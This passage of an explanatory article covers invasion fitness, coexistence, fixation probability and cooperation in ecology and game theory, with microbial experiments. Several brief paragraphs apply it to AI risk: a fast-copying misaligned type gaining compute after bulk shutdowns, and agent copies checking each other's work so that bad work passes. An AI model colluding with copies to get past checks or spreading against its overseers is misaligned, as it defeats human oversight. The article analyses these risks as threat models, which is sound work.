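All three types can coexist stably, at densities of about 0.05, 0.15 and 0.28. Without type 1, a priority effect determines which of the other two wins. If type 2 wins, it settles at 0.61, and type 1's invasion fitness is 0.55 − 1.1 × 0.61 = −0.12. If type 3 wins, it settles at 0.42, and type 1's invasion fitness is 0.55 − 1.2 × 0.42 = 0.05. The test therefore gives contradictory results for type 1. Barabás and colleagues report that type 1 can grow from arbitrarily small numbers and join the other two types, for a wide range of those two types' starting densities.

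### Rock, paper, scissors

Success in every possible invasion does not guarantee coexistence either. For example, rock, paper and scissors could be three types that each have a = 1 and put a pressure of 1 on themselves. Rock puts a pressure of 1.2 on scissors, which it beats, and only 0.9 on paper, which beats it. Likewise, paper puts 1.2 on rock and 0.9 on scissors, and scissors puts 1.2 on paper and 0.9 on rock.

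No two of these types can coexist on their own, so every settled population missing a type contains only one. Another type can invade each of these populations. Among rocks, paper grows at a rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while scissors shrink at a rate of 0.2. Paper takes over, then scissors invade paper, and rock invades scissors.

However, types decline faster than they recover. Suppose rock dominates for a time T. Scissors shrink at a rate of 0.2 during that time and grow at only 0.1 once paper has taken over, so they need a time of 2T to become common again. Each period of dominance therefore lasts about twice as long as the one before, and the rare types fall to ever lower numbers. In the equations they never quite reach zero, but in any real population one of them would soon die out. The type it used to beat would then have no competitor that could beat it, and would eliminate the third type.

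If the pressure of 0.9 is reduced to 0.7, paper grows among rocks at a rate of 0.3, and each type's period of dominance lasts only two thirds as long as the one before. The swings die down until all three types coexist at a density of about 0.34 each. The same invasions succeed and fail as before, so predicting the outcome requires the sizes of the invasion fitnesses as well as their signs.

The mathematician Josef Hofbauer devised a test that uses those sizes. We give each type a positive weight and, for every community that lacks at least one type, add up the weighted invasion fitnesses, counting residents as zero. If some choice of weights makes all of these sums positive, every type persists. With equal weights, the sum in a population of rocks is proportional to 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 in the version that settles down and to 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 in the version that spirals outwards. In the version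 that spirals outwards, no other weights make all the sums positive either.

### Invasion graphs

Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022), in *Permanence via invasion graphs*, worked out when the signs alone are enough. They map every possible route from one community to another. For Lotka-Volterra equations this takes three steps:

1. For each combination of types, including the empty habitat, find out whether there is an equilibrium at which all of them are present. Each combination that has one becomes a point on the graph.
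2. At each of these points, calculate the invasion fitness of every missing type.
3. Draw an arrow from community S to community T if every type that is in T but not in S can invade S, and no type that is in S but not in T can invade T.

If the arrows form no loops, the signs are enough to determine whether all the types coexist. They coexist, from any starting numbers above zero, exactly when each incomplete community can be invaded by at least one of the types it is missing. Rock, paper, scissors forms a loop, so this theorem does not apply to it.

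The graph also shows when coexistence depends on the starting point. In the three-type example with contradictory answers, neither type 1 nor type 3 can invade a population made up only of type 2. A community that starts this way therefore keeps the others out, even though all three could coexist.

Spaak and Schreiber (2023), in *Building modern coexistence theory from the ground up*, applied the method to a Lotka-Volterra model of six competing plant species. In pairs, species 4 drives out species 6, and species 6 drives out species 5. Yet all three persist in the final community with species 1 and 2. Pairwise tests would not have shown that species 5 cannot invade a community of species 1, 2 and 6 but can once species 4 has joined them.

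Similarly, if developers tested a new AI system against each existing type separately, a system that failed to spread in every test might still spread in a mixed population, because one resident type could suppress another that would have kept it out.

The method can require calculating up to 5,120 invasion growth rates for ten species. Spaak and Schreiber note that the graph represents how a community assembles only if newcomers arrive in tiny numbers and far enough apart in time for the community to settle after each arrival.

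### Invaders that displace several residents or bring about a collapse

A successful invader may join the residents or replace one or more of them. Le, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the invader-driven replicator dynamics*, found exact conditions for each outcome in a simple case. They assume that a type has the same growth rate when rare, λ, in a population of any other single type. In a community of k coexisting types, a newcomer's invasion fitness is then λ − Q, where

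Q = (k − 1) / (1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λₖ)

In one of the paper's examples, three residents with λ values of 1, 0.674 and 0.536 coexist. This gives Q = 0.46, so the residents keep out a fourth type with a λ of 0.342. The paper's conditions give the following outcomes for other newcomers.

| Newcomer's λ | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.46 | It dies out |
| 0.46 to 0.80 | It joins all three residents |
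| 0.80 to 2.07 | It displaces the weakest resident |
| Above 2.07 | It displaces the two weakest |

Each weaker type that joins raises Q, so the community becomes harder to enter. If λ values are drawn at random between 0 and 1, about √(2N) of N types can coexist, or about 14 out of 100.

In this model, an invader that displaces a resident always survives. In other models, a type with positive invasion fitness can spread and then die out. Spaak and Schreiber describe three competitors and a predator that eats two of them. The predator invades because it has plenty of prey. But by reducing its prey, it allows the third competitor to drive both prey out, and then the predator starves, leaving only the third competitor. The predator's invasion fitness does not predict this outcome. Theorists call such cases "the resident strikes back".

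An invasion can even destroy the whole population. Barabás and colleagues describe two very similar types whose individuals grow faster when the total density is higher. The resident settles at a density of 0.375. The mutant has a slightly lower maximum growth rate (1.821 instead of 1.833) but suffers slightly less from competition with residents. Its invasion fitness is just above zero, so it spreads. As it replaces the resident, the total density falls below the level that either type needs to survive, and both die out.

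The mutant could exploit the density on which the resident's success had depended, but could not maintain it. Defectors in the prisoner's dilemma similarly lower the average payoff, but the population survives. Whether an invader can spread therefore does not determine whether the population can survive its spread.

### Fluctuating conditions

Residents do not always settle at a fixed density. If conditions vary, competitors can coexist by doing well at different times. Barabás and colleagues give the example of two bird species that compete for nest sites, one suited to the wet season and the other to the dry season. Each species meets little competition in its best season, so it can recover when it is rare.

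Fluctuations can even allow several types to live on one food, which is impossible when all densities are steady. Hofbauer and Schreiber analysed three microbes competing for a single nutrient in a laboratory vessel, where the flow rises and falls regularly around an average of 0.4675. All three persist when the flow swings by 0.3 in each direction, but the third species disappears at 0.325 and the second at 0.275. At 0.2, only the third remains. Coexistence that relies on fluctuations may therefore require their size to stay within a narrow range.

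Sudden disasters can also reverse the outcome of competition. Ferragu, Marguet and Smadi (2026), in *Competitive Lotka-Volterra Systems with Random Catastrophes*, added events that strike at random times, on average r times per unit of time. In each catastrophe, every individual of type i survives with a probability Θᵢ, which varies from one catastrophe to the next. They proved that the usual invasion test still works if we replace each intrinsic growth rate with

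āᵢ = aᵢ + r × (average of ln Θᵢ)

and calculate the invasion fitness as

fᵢⱼ = āᵢ − (bᵢⱼ/bⱼⱼ) āⱼ

This holds as long as both ā₁ and ā₂ are positive, which means each type could survive the catastrophes on its own. The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so catastrophes always lower ā. The result doesn't depend on whether the worst catastrophes for one type are also the worst for the other.

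In an example from Ferragu and colleagues, type 1 grows three times as fast as type 2 (a₁ = 3, a₂ = 1) but suffers badly from competition (b₁₁ = 7, b₁₂ = 4, b₂₁ = b₂₂ = 1). Type 2's chance of surviving a catastrophe is always 1/8 higher than type 1's. Even so, they report that type 1 dies out when there are no catastrophes, coexists with type 2 when r is 1, and drives type 2 out when r is 1.8.

They list type 1's chance of survival as spread evenly between 1/8 and 5/8, but their formula would then give coexistence only for r between about 0.53 and 0.98. An upper limit of 7/8 reproduces all three outcomes. With that limit, the average logarithm of survival is −0.81 for type 1 and −0.54 for type 2, which gives these figures:

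| Catastrophe rate r | ā₁ | ā₂ | f₁₂ | f₂₁ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.57 | Type 2 wins |
| 1 | 2.19 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.15 | Both persist |
| 1.8 | 1.54 | 0.03 | 1.42 | −0.19 | Type 1 wins |

Each catastrophe does more damage to type 1 than to type 2, but type 1 grows fast enough to make up for it. Competition from type 2 is what holds type 1 back. Without catastrophes, type 2 alone settles at a density of 1 and lowers a rare type 1's growth rate by 4. With 1.8 catastrophes per unit of time, type 2's average density is only about 0.03, so it lowers type 1's growth rate by only about 0.13. Catastrophes keep both populations small, and in small populations fast growth matters more than the ability to withstand competition.

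Catastrophes change the fitness ratio of the two types but not their niche overlap. The overlap stays at 0.76, so the types can coexist when the fitness ratio is between 0.76 and 1.32. The ratio rises from 0.57 to 0.90 and then to about 9, passing through this range. If the overlap were above one, no catastrophe rate would allow coexistence. This agrees with Barabás and colleagues, who concluded that disturbances do not promote diversity merely by killing individuals and so weakening competition.

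The average of the logarithm matters here because losses multiply, as they do for a type that alternates between good and bad weeks. At a rate of 1.8, the plain average of survival would give type 2 an invasion fitness of about +0.10 among type 1, which suggests that it could return, but the correct value is −0.19. The plain average is misleading because a few lucky populations that escape the worst catastrophes raise it, while a typical population shrinks.

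In general, catastrophes favour type 1 if

a₁/a₂ > (average of ln Θ₁) / (average of ln Θ₂)

In the example, type 1 grows 3 times as fast and its logarithmic losses are only 1.5 times as large, so more frequent catastrophes help it.

Shutting down AI systems in bulk could have the same effect. Suppose a misaligned type copies itself quickly but loses to well-behaved systems when competing for computing power. If operators respond to incidents by shutting down a large fraction of all running systems, they free up computing power, and the fast copier may be the first to take it. This could happen even if each shutdown removed a larger fraction of the misaligned systems than of the others. A shutdown that removed only misaligned systems would not carry this risk, because it would leave their competitors in place.

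## Theory of chance, minimum numbers and clusters

A new type often begins with a single individual, which may die before it reproduces even if its type grows by 10% a week on average. Positive invasion fitness therefore means that an invasion is possible, but its probability has to be calculated separately.

### The chance that one newcomer survives

Suppose each newcomer gives birth at a rate b and dies at a rate d, and newcomers are too rare to affect one another. Mathematicians call this a *birth-death process*. Let q be the chance that one newcomer's line eventually dies out. The first thing that happens to the newcomer is either death, with probability d/(b + d), or a birth, with probability b/(b + d). After a birth there are two individuals, and the chance that both of their lines die out is q². So

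q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. The chance that the line has died out by a given generation starts at zero and rises towards the smaller solution. If births exceed deaths, the smaller one is d/b, and the newcomer's line survives with probability

1 − d/b

With b = 1.1 and d = 1, a newcomer has a 9% chance of founding a lasting line, even though the type's invasion fitness is positive (0.1). About half of all lines die out within one average lifespan and 86% within ten.

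A type with b = 0.2 and d = 0.1 has the same invasion fitness of 0.1, but a 50% chance of survival. Its individuals live ten times as long, so each has more time to reproduce before the line dies out by chance.

Surviving lines are larger than you would expect from the growth rate alone. With b = 1.1 and d = 1, the average size of all lines, including the dead ones, grows as e^(0.1t). About 1 line in 11 survives, so the survivors must average 11 times that size. This puts their average size about 24 units of time ahead of e^(0.1t).

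The chance that all the newcomers' lines die out falls quickly as their number grows. With n newcomers alive, it is (d/b)ⁿ, which drops below 1% once n reaches 49.

### Repeated introductions

The same formula covers repeated attempts. If 25 newcomers arrive independently, each with a 9% chance, then the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1/1.1)²⁵ = 91%

Invaders have the same overall chance of success whether they arrive together or one at a time, as long as each succeeds or fails independently and its chance doesn't depend on whether others are present. Ecologists can use field records of how many animals people released to test the prediction that more arrivals bring more success.

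The chance that at least one newcomer succeeds depends heavily on whether their outcomes are independent. Suppose a newcomer has an 18% chance of success in good seasons and none in bad ones, and half of all seasons are good. Its overall chance is still 9%. If 25 newcomers arrive in 25 different seasons, the chance of at least one success is still 91%, but if they all arrive in the same season, it is only about 50%.

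A strategy that is unlikely to spread from any one occurrence will almost certainly spread if it arises often enough. If a misaligned strategy arises 10,000 times among AI systems, and each occurrence has an independent 0.1% chance of spreading, the chance that at least one spreads is 99.995%.

When the resident population rises and falls in a regular cycle, as predators and their prey often do, a mutant's chance of invading also depends on when in the cycle it appears. Billiard, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutant invasion in stochastic individual-based models with cyclic resident dynamics*, proved that the sign of the mutant's average growth rate over one cycle still determines whether a single mutant can invade. But in their examples of predators and prey, competitors, and species that help each other, its chance of success varied over the cycle by a factor of 2 to 600.

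They also found that a mutant's invasion fitness equals the average, over the cycle, of its birth rate multiplied by its chance of success. With constant rates, this gives b × (1 − d/b) = b − d. Invasion fitness therefore determines the average chance, weighted by births, but not how the chance varies around that average. For random catastrophes, Ferragu and colleagues similarly calculate a newcomer's chance as the survival probability of a branching process, a model in which individuals reproduce independently.

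### Taking over a finite population

To model a whole takeover, rather than just a newcomer's early survival, theorists often use the *Moran process*, in which the population has a fixed size N. At each step, one individual reproduces, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness. Its offspring has the same type and replaces a randomly chosen individual. Without new mutations, the population eventually consists of a single type. The *fixation probability* is the chance that one newcomer's descendants take over the whole population.

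Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give the general formula. Let γᵢ be a resident's fitness divided by a newcomer's fitness when there are i newcomers. Then

fixation probability = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂…γₙ₋₁), with n = N

If a newcomer always has r times the fitness of a resident, every γ is 1/r and the formula becomes

fixation probability = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

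In a large population, this is close to 1 − 1/r for a newcomer with an advantage, the same as the survival chance in the birth-death process. A *neutral* newcomer, which has the same fitness as the residents, has a fixation probability of 1/N, because everyone alive in the distant future will descend from one member of the present population, and each member is equally likely to be that ancestor.

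| Population size | 10% fitter (r = 1.1) | Neutral (r = 1) | 10% less fit (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.8% | 10% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 1% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.1% | Practically 0 |

Luck can therefore carry a harmful type through a group of ten fairly often, but hardly ever through a group of a hundred.

### The one-third rule

In contests between strategies, a newcomer's fitness changes as its numbers grow. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, studied pairs of strategies that each resist the other once they are common. Their main example is tit-for-tat against constant defection in a prisoner's dilemma. Each round pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Over an average of ten rounds, the payoffs are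 as follows:

| Payoff to | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defector | 14 | 10 |

A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9 while they earn 10, so in an infinite population it cannot invade. The invasion barrier is again loss/(loss + gain). The loss is 10 − 9 = 1. Against a tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat earns 30 and a defector earns 14, so the gain is 16. The barrier is 1/17, or about 5.9% of the population.

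In a finite population, a newcomer can cross the barrier by chance. Without selection, a single newcomer in a population of size N has a 1/N probability of taking over. Nowak and colleagues say that selection on balance favours the takeover if the actual probability is higher than this. They proved that when the population is large and payoffs only weakly affect fitness, this happens exactly when the barrier is below one third.

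The figure of one third comes from the fixation formula. The first factor, γ₁, appears in every term after the 1 and the last factor in only one, so payoffs when newcomers are few count for more. Payoffs when the newcomers' share is x have a weight proportional to 1 − x, and the average of x with these weights is 1/3. A newcomer that earns more than the residents when it makes up a third of the population is more likely to take over than a neutral one, even if it earns less than they do when rare.

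Suppose there are 20 players and fitness is 0.99 plus 1% of the average payoff. One tit-for-tat player is 5% of this population, just below the barrier. Selection works against tit-for-tat when one or two players use it and favours it when three or more do. The full formula gives it a 6.6% chance of taking over, compared with 5% for a neutral newcomer. With 100,000 players and the same effect of payoffs on fitness, tit-for-tat would have to grow to about 5,900 players against selection, and its chance of taking over is practically zero.

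In one game that Taylor and colleagues analysed, the barrier is 22%, and selection favours the newcomer's takeover only in populations of 10 to 76. In smaller populations, the newcomer's presence helps its few competitors too much. In larger ones, the newcomer must spread to too many individuals to reach the barrier.

Nowak and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of an ESS for a population of size N. Selection must oppose the first newcomer, and the newcomer's fixation probability must be below 1/N. In a large population, the usual ESS condition is necessary but not sufficient.

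They also describe an extreme case in which a lone newcomer earns 9 among residents who earn 10, but two newcomers that meet earn an enormous amount. The newcomer then only needs to reproduce once before it dies, and the chance of that is 9/(9 + 10), or 47%. Few real cases will come close, because the joint payoff has to make up for how rarely two newcomers meet in a big population. Still, a newcomer's disadvantage when alone does little to protect the residents if newcomers gain a great deal from meeting each other.

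### When faster growth means a lower chance

Many ecologists have used the size of invasion fitness to measure how securely a species can establish itself or persist, because it is fairly easy to calculate. Pande, Fung and colleagues objected that the chance of establishment can fall while the mean growth rate rises (*Mean growth rate when rare is not a reliable metric for persistence*, 2020).

This could happen in a forest where half of the trees die each year and seedlings fill the gaps in proportion to each species' seeds. Suppose a rare species produces twice as many seeds per tree as its competitors in good years and half as many in bad years. It multiplies by 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 in a good year and by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in a bad year. Over one good year and one bad year, it grows by 12.5%, because the surviving adults limit its losses in the bad year. Ecologists call this the *storage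 effect*. If the years become more extreme, so that the species produces four times as many seeds per tree as its competitors in good years and a quarter as many in bad years, it grows by 56% over the two years. But it now shrinks by 37.5% in a bad year instead of 25%, so a run of bad years is more likely to wipe out a small group.

Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb (2022), in *Quantifying invasibility*, proposed replacing the mean growth rate with a direct estimate of the chance of invasion. Their formulas separate two kinds of luck. The births and deaths of individuals are one source, and this luck averages out as a group grows. Changes in the environment are the other, and they affect all members at once, so a larger group is no protection against them. When fluctuations are small, their simpler formula for the chance that n founders grow to a very large number reduces to

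chance ≈ 1 − (1 + nS/I)^(−2g/S)

Here g is the mean growth rate (the average of the logarithm), I is the variance due to individual luck and S is the variance due to shared luck, all measured over one period of steady environmental conditions. Take 20 founders with I = 1:

| Mean growth rate g | Shared variance S | Chance of invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.01 | 52% |
| 0.025 | 0.10 | 42% |

The second population grows 25% faster on average, but its chance of establishment is ten percentage points lower.

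A second formula, which uses a more accurate approximation, also works for strong fluctuations. Pande and colleagues compared it with simulations of three models, including one of tropical trees with recruitment rates from field data. Its predictions closely matched the simulated chances of invasion. Those chances varied widely among populations with the same mean growth rate, partly because that rate does not account for the number of founders. Their formulas extend a measure that Dean and Shnerb (2020) proposed in *Stochasticity-induced stabilization in ecology and evolution* to include individual luck.

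The new formulas require estimates of two variances as well as a mean, and errors in counting a population can make its environment look more variable than it is. The formulas also assume that conditions change several times during the invasion. If conditions change more slowly, one can calculate the chance for each kind of environment separately and average the results.

Ellner, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Comment on Pande et al. (2020)*, accepted the facts of the original critique but thought it overstated their importance. They simulated how long competing species persist in communities of different sizes. The weaker species' persistence time rose steeply with community size when its invasion fitness was positive, but only slightly when it was negative. They concluded that researchers should first find out what makes invasion fitness positive, and turn to other measures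 of persistence where necessary.

In their response, *Invasion growth rate and its relevance to persistence* (2020), Pande, Fung and colleagues agreed that the sign of the invasion growth rate matters but doubted that its size adds much once the sign is known. *Coexistence and Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems* (2025) also supports the sign's importance by extending the theorem about invasion graphs without loops to models with sudden shocks.

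The critics have the better case for the early stage of an invasion. The simulations by Ellner and colleagues concern how long established species last, but a handful of newcomers can die out long before community size matters. The sign is reliable only when there are many more invaders than I/S, which is 100 in the first row of the table and 10 in the second.

Differences in variability can change which of two competitors has the advantage. *Asymmetric Variability* (2025) considers a species that suffers more from environmental change while its rival suffers more from individual luck. The first species can have the advantage in a small community and lose it in a large one, where environmental change dominates.

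### Types that need a minimum number

The survival formulas so far, except those for games, assume that a newcomer does equally well with or without others of its type. Under an Allee effect, newcomers do worse when rare, for example because they cannot find mates or hunt in groups.

A simple model shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose n individuals can each find a mate a fraction n/(n + h) of the time, so that h is the number at which they succeed half of the time. The growth rate per individual is then

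b × n/(n + h) − d

This is negative when n is small and positive once n exceeds

minimum number = h × d/(b − d)

With b = 1.1, d = 1 and h = 5, the minimum number is 50. Below it the group tends to shrink, and above it the group tends to grow. Luck blurs the boundary, but for this model we can calculate the chance of survival exactly, ignoring any upper limit on numbers:

| Founders arriving together | Survival without an Allee effect | Survival with the Allee effect |
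|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.00006% |
| 25 | 91% | 5% |
| 50 | 99% | 38% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 92% |

Repeated introductions now work very differently. If 100 founders arrive together, they succeed 92% of the time. If they arrive one at a time, and each line that fails dies out before the next founder arrives, the chance that any succeeds is about 0.006%.

The minimum number is also very sensitive to the death rate when births only just exceed deaths. If people find and remove individuals at a rate of 0.05, d rises from 1 to 1.05 and the minimum number rises from 50 to 105. At a rate of 0.1, no group is large enough to grow.

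### Clusters of cooperators and accomplices

A type that does well only among its own kind can spread while rare in the whole population if its members meet each other often, as relatives that stay close together do. Biologists call this tendency to meet one's own type *assortment*.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton worked out how much assortment cooperation needs in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). They used the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 0.9 chance of another round, which gives ten rounds on average. Suppose a small cluster of tit-for-tat players arrives among constant defectors, and a fraction p of its members' meetings are with each other. Its members earn 30 in those meetings and 9 in the rest. The defectors meet the cluster so rarely that they still earn 10, so the cluster can invade if

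30p + 9(1 − p) > 10

This simplifies to p > 1/21, or about 4.8%. In a population of a million defectors, 20 tit-for-tat players have an advantage if one in 20 of their meetings is with each other. If 50,000 tit-for-tat players meet others at random, they are at a disadvantage, because they make up only 5% of the population and the barrier is 5.9%. The barrier is higher than 4.8% because defectors meet tit-for-tat players more often when mixing is random, and exploit them in the first round.

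Shorter relationships require more assortment. If pairs play only four rounds on average, the cluster needs 11% of its meetings to be internal.

Clustering does not help defectors invade tit-for-tat. A defector earns 14 against tit-for-tat but only 10 against another defector, so clustering moves its payoff further below the 30 that residents earn from each other. Cooperation based on tit-for-tat can therefore enter a population in a cluster and then keep clusters of defectors out. This protection isn't permanent. The review *Game theory in biology* recounts that researchers soon noted that tit-for-tat is not an ESS, and unconditional cooperators that drift in can let defectors invade.

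The calculation does not depend on whether the newcomers' success is good for anyone else. Suppose that clerks work in pairs and copy whichever behaviour pays best. Honest clerks earn 10. A clerk who tries to steal earns 9 with an honest partner, who reports the attempt, and 30 with a partner who joins in. Stealing then spreads once thieves spend more than 4.8% of their shifts with each other. In general, a type that fails alone can invade if

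p > (resident's payoff − payoff when alone) / (payoff with an accomplice − payoff when alone)

The same condition would apply to AI agents that need a checker's cooperation to pass off bad work. If a manager assigns partners at random, p roughly equals the type's share of the population, so agents of a rare type hardly ever work together. If one system starts several copies of itself and they check each other's work, p may be close to 100% even when the type is extremely rare overall.

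### Secret handshakes and mimics

Individuals that cannot choose where they live or work may still be able to recognise their own kind. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) considered games with several ESSs, some with higher payoffs than others. He introduced a mutant that gives a costless signal, which became known as the *secret handshake*. The mutant plays the higher-payoff strategy with individuals that give the signal and behaves as the residents do with all others.

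The handshake removes the risk of being the only one to cooperate. Suppose the newcomers defect against anyone who does not signal and play tit-for-tat with anyone who does. With the ten-round payoffs, they earn 10 from defectors, as the defectors do, and 30 from each other. They lose nothing while they are alone and gain as soon as two of them meet, so they need no minimum level of assortment. If signalling reduces their payoff by 0.5 points per meeting, they need only 2.5% of their meetings to be with each other.

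A signal is easy to abuse if others can copy it. Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* describes how imitators follow the first mutants. If each pair meets for only one round, handshakers earn 3 from each other, but a mimic that gives the signal and then defects earns 5 from them, so mimics invade. Once mimics have taken over, everyone defects again and earns 1. If signalling lowers a player's payoff, defectors that don't signal then replace the mimics, and another secret handshake can invade. The published version of the paper shows that cooperation still occurs for a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare.

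Mimics succeed because handshakers rely on the signal alone. If pairs meet for ten rounds and handshakers retaliate, a mimic earns only 14 while the residents earn 30, so it cannot invade. Mimicry also fails in Robson's games, where the strategy with the higher payoff is an ESS and a player who signals and then departs from it does worse.

In repeated games, players' opening moves can serve as a signal, so they may not need a separate one. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* reports that strategies that recognise their own kind evolved in Moran-process simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

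Mimicry can also help defend against harmful groups. An investigator who learns the thieves' signal can pose as an accomplice and identify those who respond. If enough apparent accomplices are investigators, thieves can no longer rely on the signal and must again guess which partners will report them.

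## Tests with living organisms

Biologists can test the theory directly by adding a few individuals of one type to a population of another and counting both later. Microbes work best because they fit in small vials and go through hundreds of generations a year. Introduced plants and animals provide evidence on a much larger scale, but people released them for other purposes, so the results are harder to interpret than those of an experiment.

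### Five species of bacteria

*Characterizing a stable five-species microbial community for use in experimental evolution* (Castledine, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) tested every possible invasion among five species of bacteria. The team first mixed 46 strains in each of 48 vials and let them compete for 13 weeks. The same five types came to dominate all 48 vials. The team then took the five species from one vial and let each invade every combination of the other four. There were 15 combinations for each species, or 75 invasions in total, and the team ran six replicates of each.

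The invader started at one hundredth of the residents' density. After a week, the researchers divided the invader's growth rate by the combined growth rate of the residents, so a ratio above 1 means the invader gained share. The average ratio was above 1 in all 75 combinations, ranging from 1.12 to 4.34, and the difference from 1 was statistically significant in 71 of them.

Only five of the 75 combinations, those in which one species invades the other four, directly test whether all five species can live together. Four of these gave clear results, but the researchers could not rule out chance for *Achromobacter*. In a longer experiment, they moved 12 cultures of all five species to fresh food every week for 60 weeks, or at least 400 generations. Every species, including *Achromobacter*, survived in every culture, as the one-week test had predicted.

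The reason also agrees with theory. The researchers grew each species in liquid that it had already used and in liquid that the others had used. Four of the five species grew less in their own used liquid than in the others', a pattern that favours coexistence in the Lotka-Volterra equations.

These five species had already outlasted 41 other strains, so their success rate of 71 in 75 does not mean that rare bacteria can usually invade. The weekly move to fresh food also kept the residents from settling at a steady density, which the simplest theory assumes. The ratio therefore measures which species gain share while all of them are growing.

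### A strain that needs a partner

An invader can fail in one environment and succeed in another. *Limitation by a shared mutualist promotes coexistence of multiple competing partners* (Hammarlund, Gedeon and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that compete for the sugar lactose. One strain cannot make the amino acid methionine and the other cannot make arginine, so each needs an outside supply.

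When the researchers added plenty of both amino acids, the methionine-dependent strain's share of the population fell at all five starting frequencies they tried. In three cultures where it began at 0.6%, its share fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points in one round of growth.

Hammarlund and colleagues attribute this to the strain's slower growth, which they measured at 0.666 per hour, compared with 0.680 for its rival. But with a difference of only 0.014 per hour, the strain's share would take about 78 hours of uninterrupted growth to fall by two thirds, and that much growth would produce more cells than any flask could hold. Some other effect of growing the strains together must also hold the weaker one back. Someone relying on growth rates measured separately would have predicted the winner but badly underestimated how fast it would win.

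The team then replaced the added amino acids with a partner, a strain of *Salmonella* that releases both amino acids and feeds on waste from the *E. coli*. The methionine-dependent strain now rose from 0.6% to about half of the *E. coli* in three cultures. When it started at 98.5%, it fell by 21 percentage points. Each strain could therefore invade the other, because the common strain uses up the amino acid it needs and leaves plenty of the one the rare strain needs.

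Even with the partner present, the methionine-dependent strain lost out again when the researchers supplied the amino acids freely. Their mathematical model gave the same result. With growth rates of 1.0 and 1.1 for the two competitors, the slower one could invade only if the partner's growth rate was below 0.96. Above that rate, the partner produced enough of both amino acids that neither ran short, and the faster competitor won.

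A misaligned AI strategy could likewise die out when developers test it among copies of one model, but later spread where other systems supply something it lacks.

### Cheats among yeast

Brewer's yeast can live on table sugar by releasing an enzyme, invertase, that splits it into simpler sugars. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* describes how Jeff Gore and colleagues used this yeast in 2009 to study cooperation. A producing cell captures only about 1% of the simple sugars it makes, and the rest drift away to its neighbours. Gore's team made cheater strains that do not produce the enzyme, and so avoid the metabolic burden, and let them compete with producers. In most cases the two settled into a stable mixture, because each did better when it was rare.

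In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defectors would have taken over. Yeast differ because extra sugar helps a starving cell much more than a well-fed one. As an illustration, suppose that a cell's growth equals the square root of the sugar it gets. Producers make 1 unit of sugar each, keep 1% of it and share the rest equally with everyone, and making the enzyme lowers a cell's growth by 0.01. The growth of each type then depends on how many producers there are:

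| Producers' share of the population | Growth of a producer | Growth of a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 0.090 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Almost 100% | 0.990 | 0.995 |

A rare producer among cheats lives on the 1% of its sugar that it keeps, while a rare cheat among producers gets nearly as much sugar as they do without the burden of production. The mixture settles at about 25% producers. If growth were proportional to sugar, the private 1% would give producers the same benefit in any population, and one type would always win.

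Real yeast cells are more flexible than those in this model. According to *Games microbes play*, a summary of the experiments, simple sugar switches off enzyme production in ordinary yeast, so these cells cooperate only when they compete with cheats. Models had also predicted that spatial structure, which limits cells to interacting with their neighbours, could hinder cooperation in games of this type, but the summary reports that it always helped in the experiments.

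Cheating is also common outside the laboratory. *The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010) reports that about a tenth of yeast strains do not secrete invertase. In experiments, a mixture of cheats and producers had yielded more yeast than either type alone, and Laurence Hurst and Ivana Gudelj set out to explain why. So an invasion by cheats does not always harm the population as a whole, although it did in the prisoner's dilemma.

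The success of cheats may depend on how crowded the population is as well as on how common they are. In another yeast, some cells form clusters that settle to the bottom, and single cells can attach to these clusters without using resources to build them. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* found that the single cells benefited in dense cultures, where they often met clusters, but had trouble persisting in sparse ones, even though they multiply faster on their own. The replicator equation would capture this effect only if its payoffs changed with density.

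### Taking away the advantage of being rare

If rare species recover because they compete less with other species than with their own, removing this difference should cause diversity to collapse. *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity* (Levine and HilleRisLambers, 2009) tested this prediction with ten species of annual plants that grow on serpentine soil.

The researchers sowed twenty plots with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided evenly among ten species. In ten control plots, they collected the seeds and sowed them the next year in the proportions in which the plants had produced them. In the other ten, they measured germination, survival and seed production, and calculated how fast each species would multiply if it competed equally with all ten species. They then sowed the next year's seeds in the proportions this calculation gave. Every plot still received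 15 grams per square metre, so only the mixture differed.

After two generations, a standard measure of diversity was one third lower in the plots without the rarity advantage. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers simulated ten identical species 100,000 times, and such a difference appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. In a separate experiment, they varied how common each species was and found that species grew faster when rare.

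Two generations are too few to see any species disappear. When the researchers extended the calculation, a species of sage made up 99.9% of the community after 15 years by one method and 29 years by another. These figures depend on their model of plant growth, although it fitted the data better than the seven alternatives they tried.

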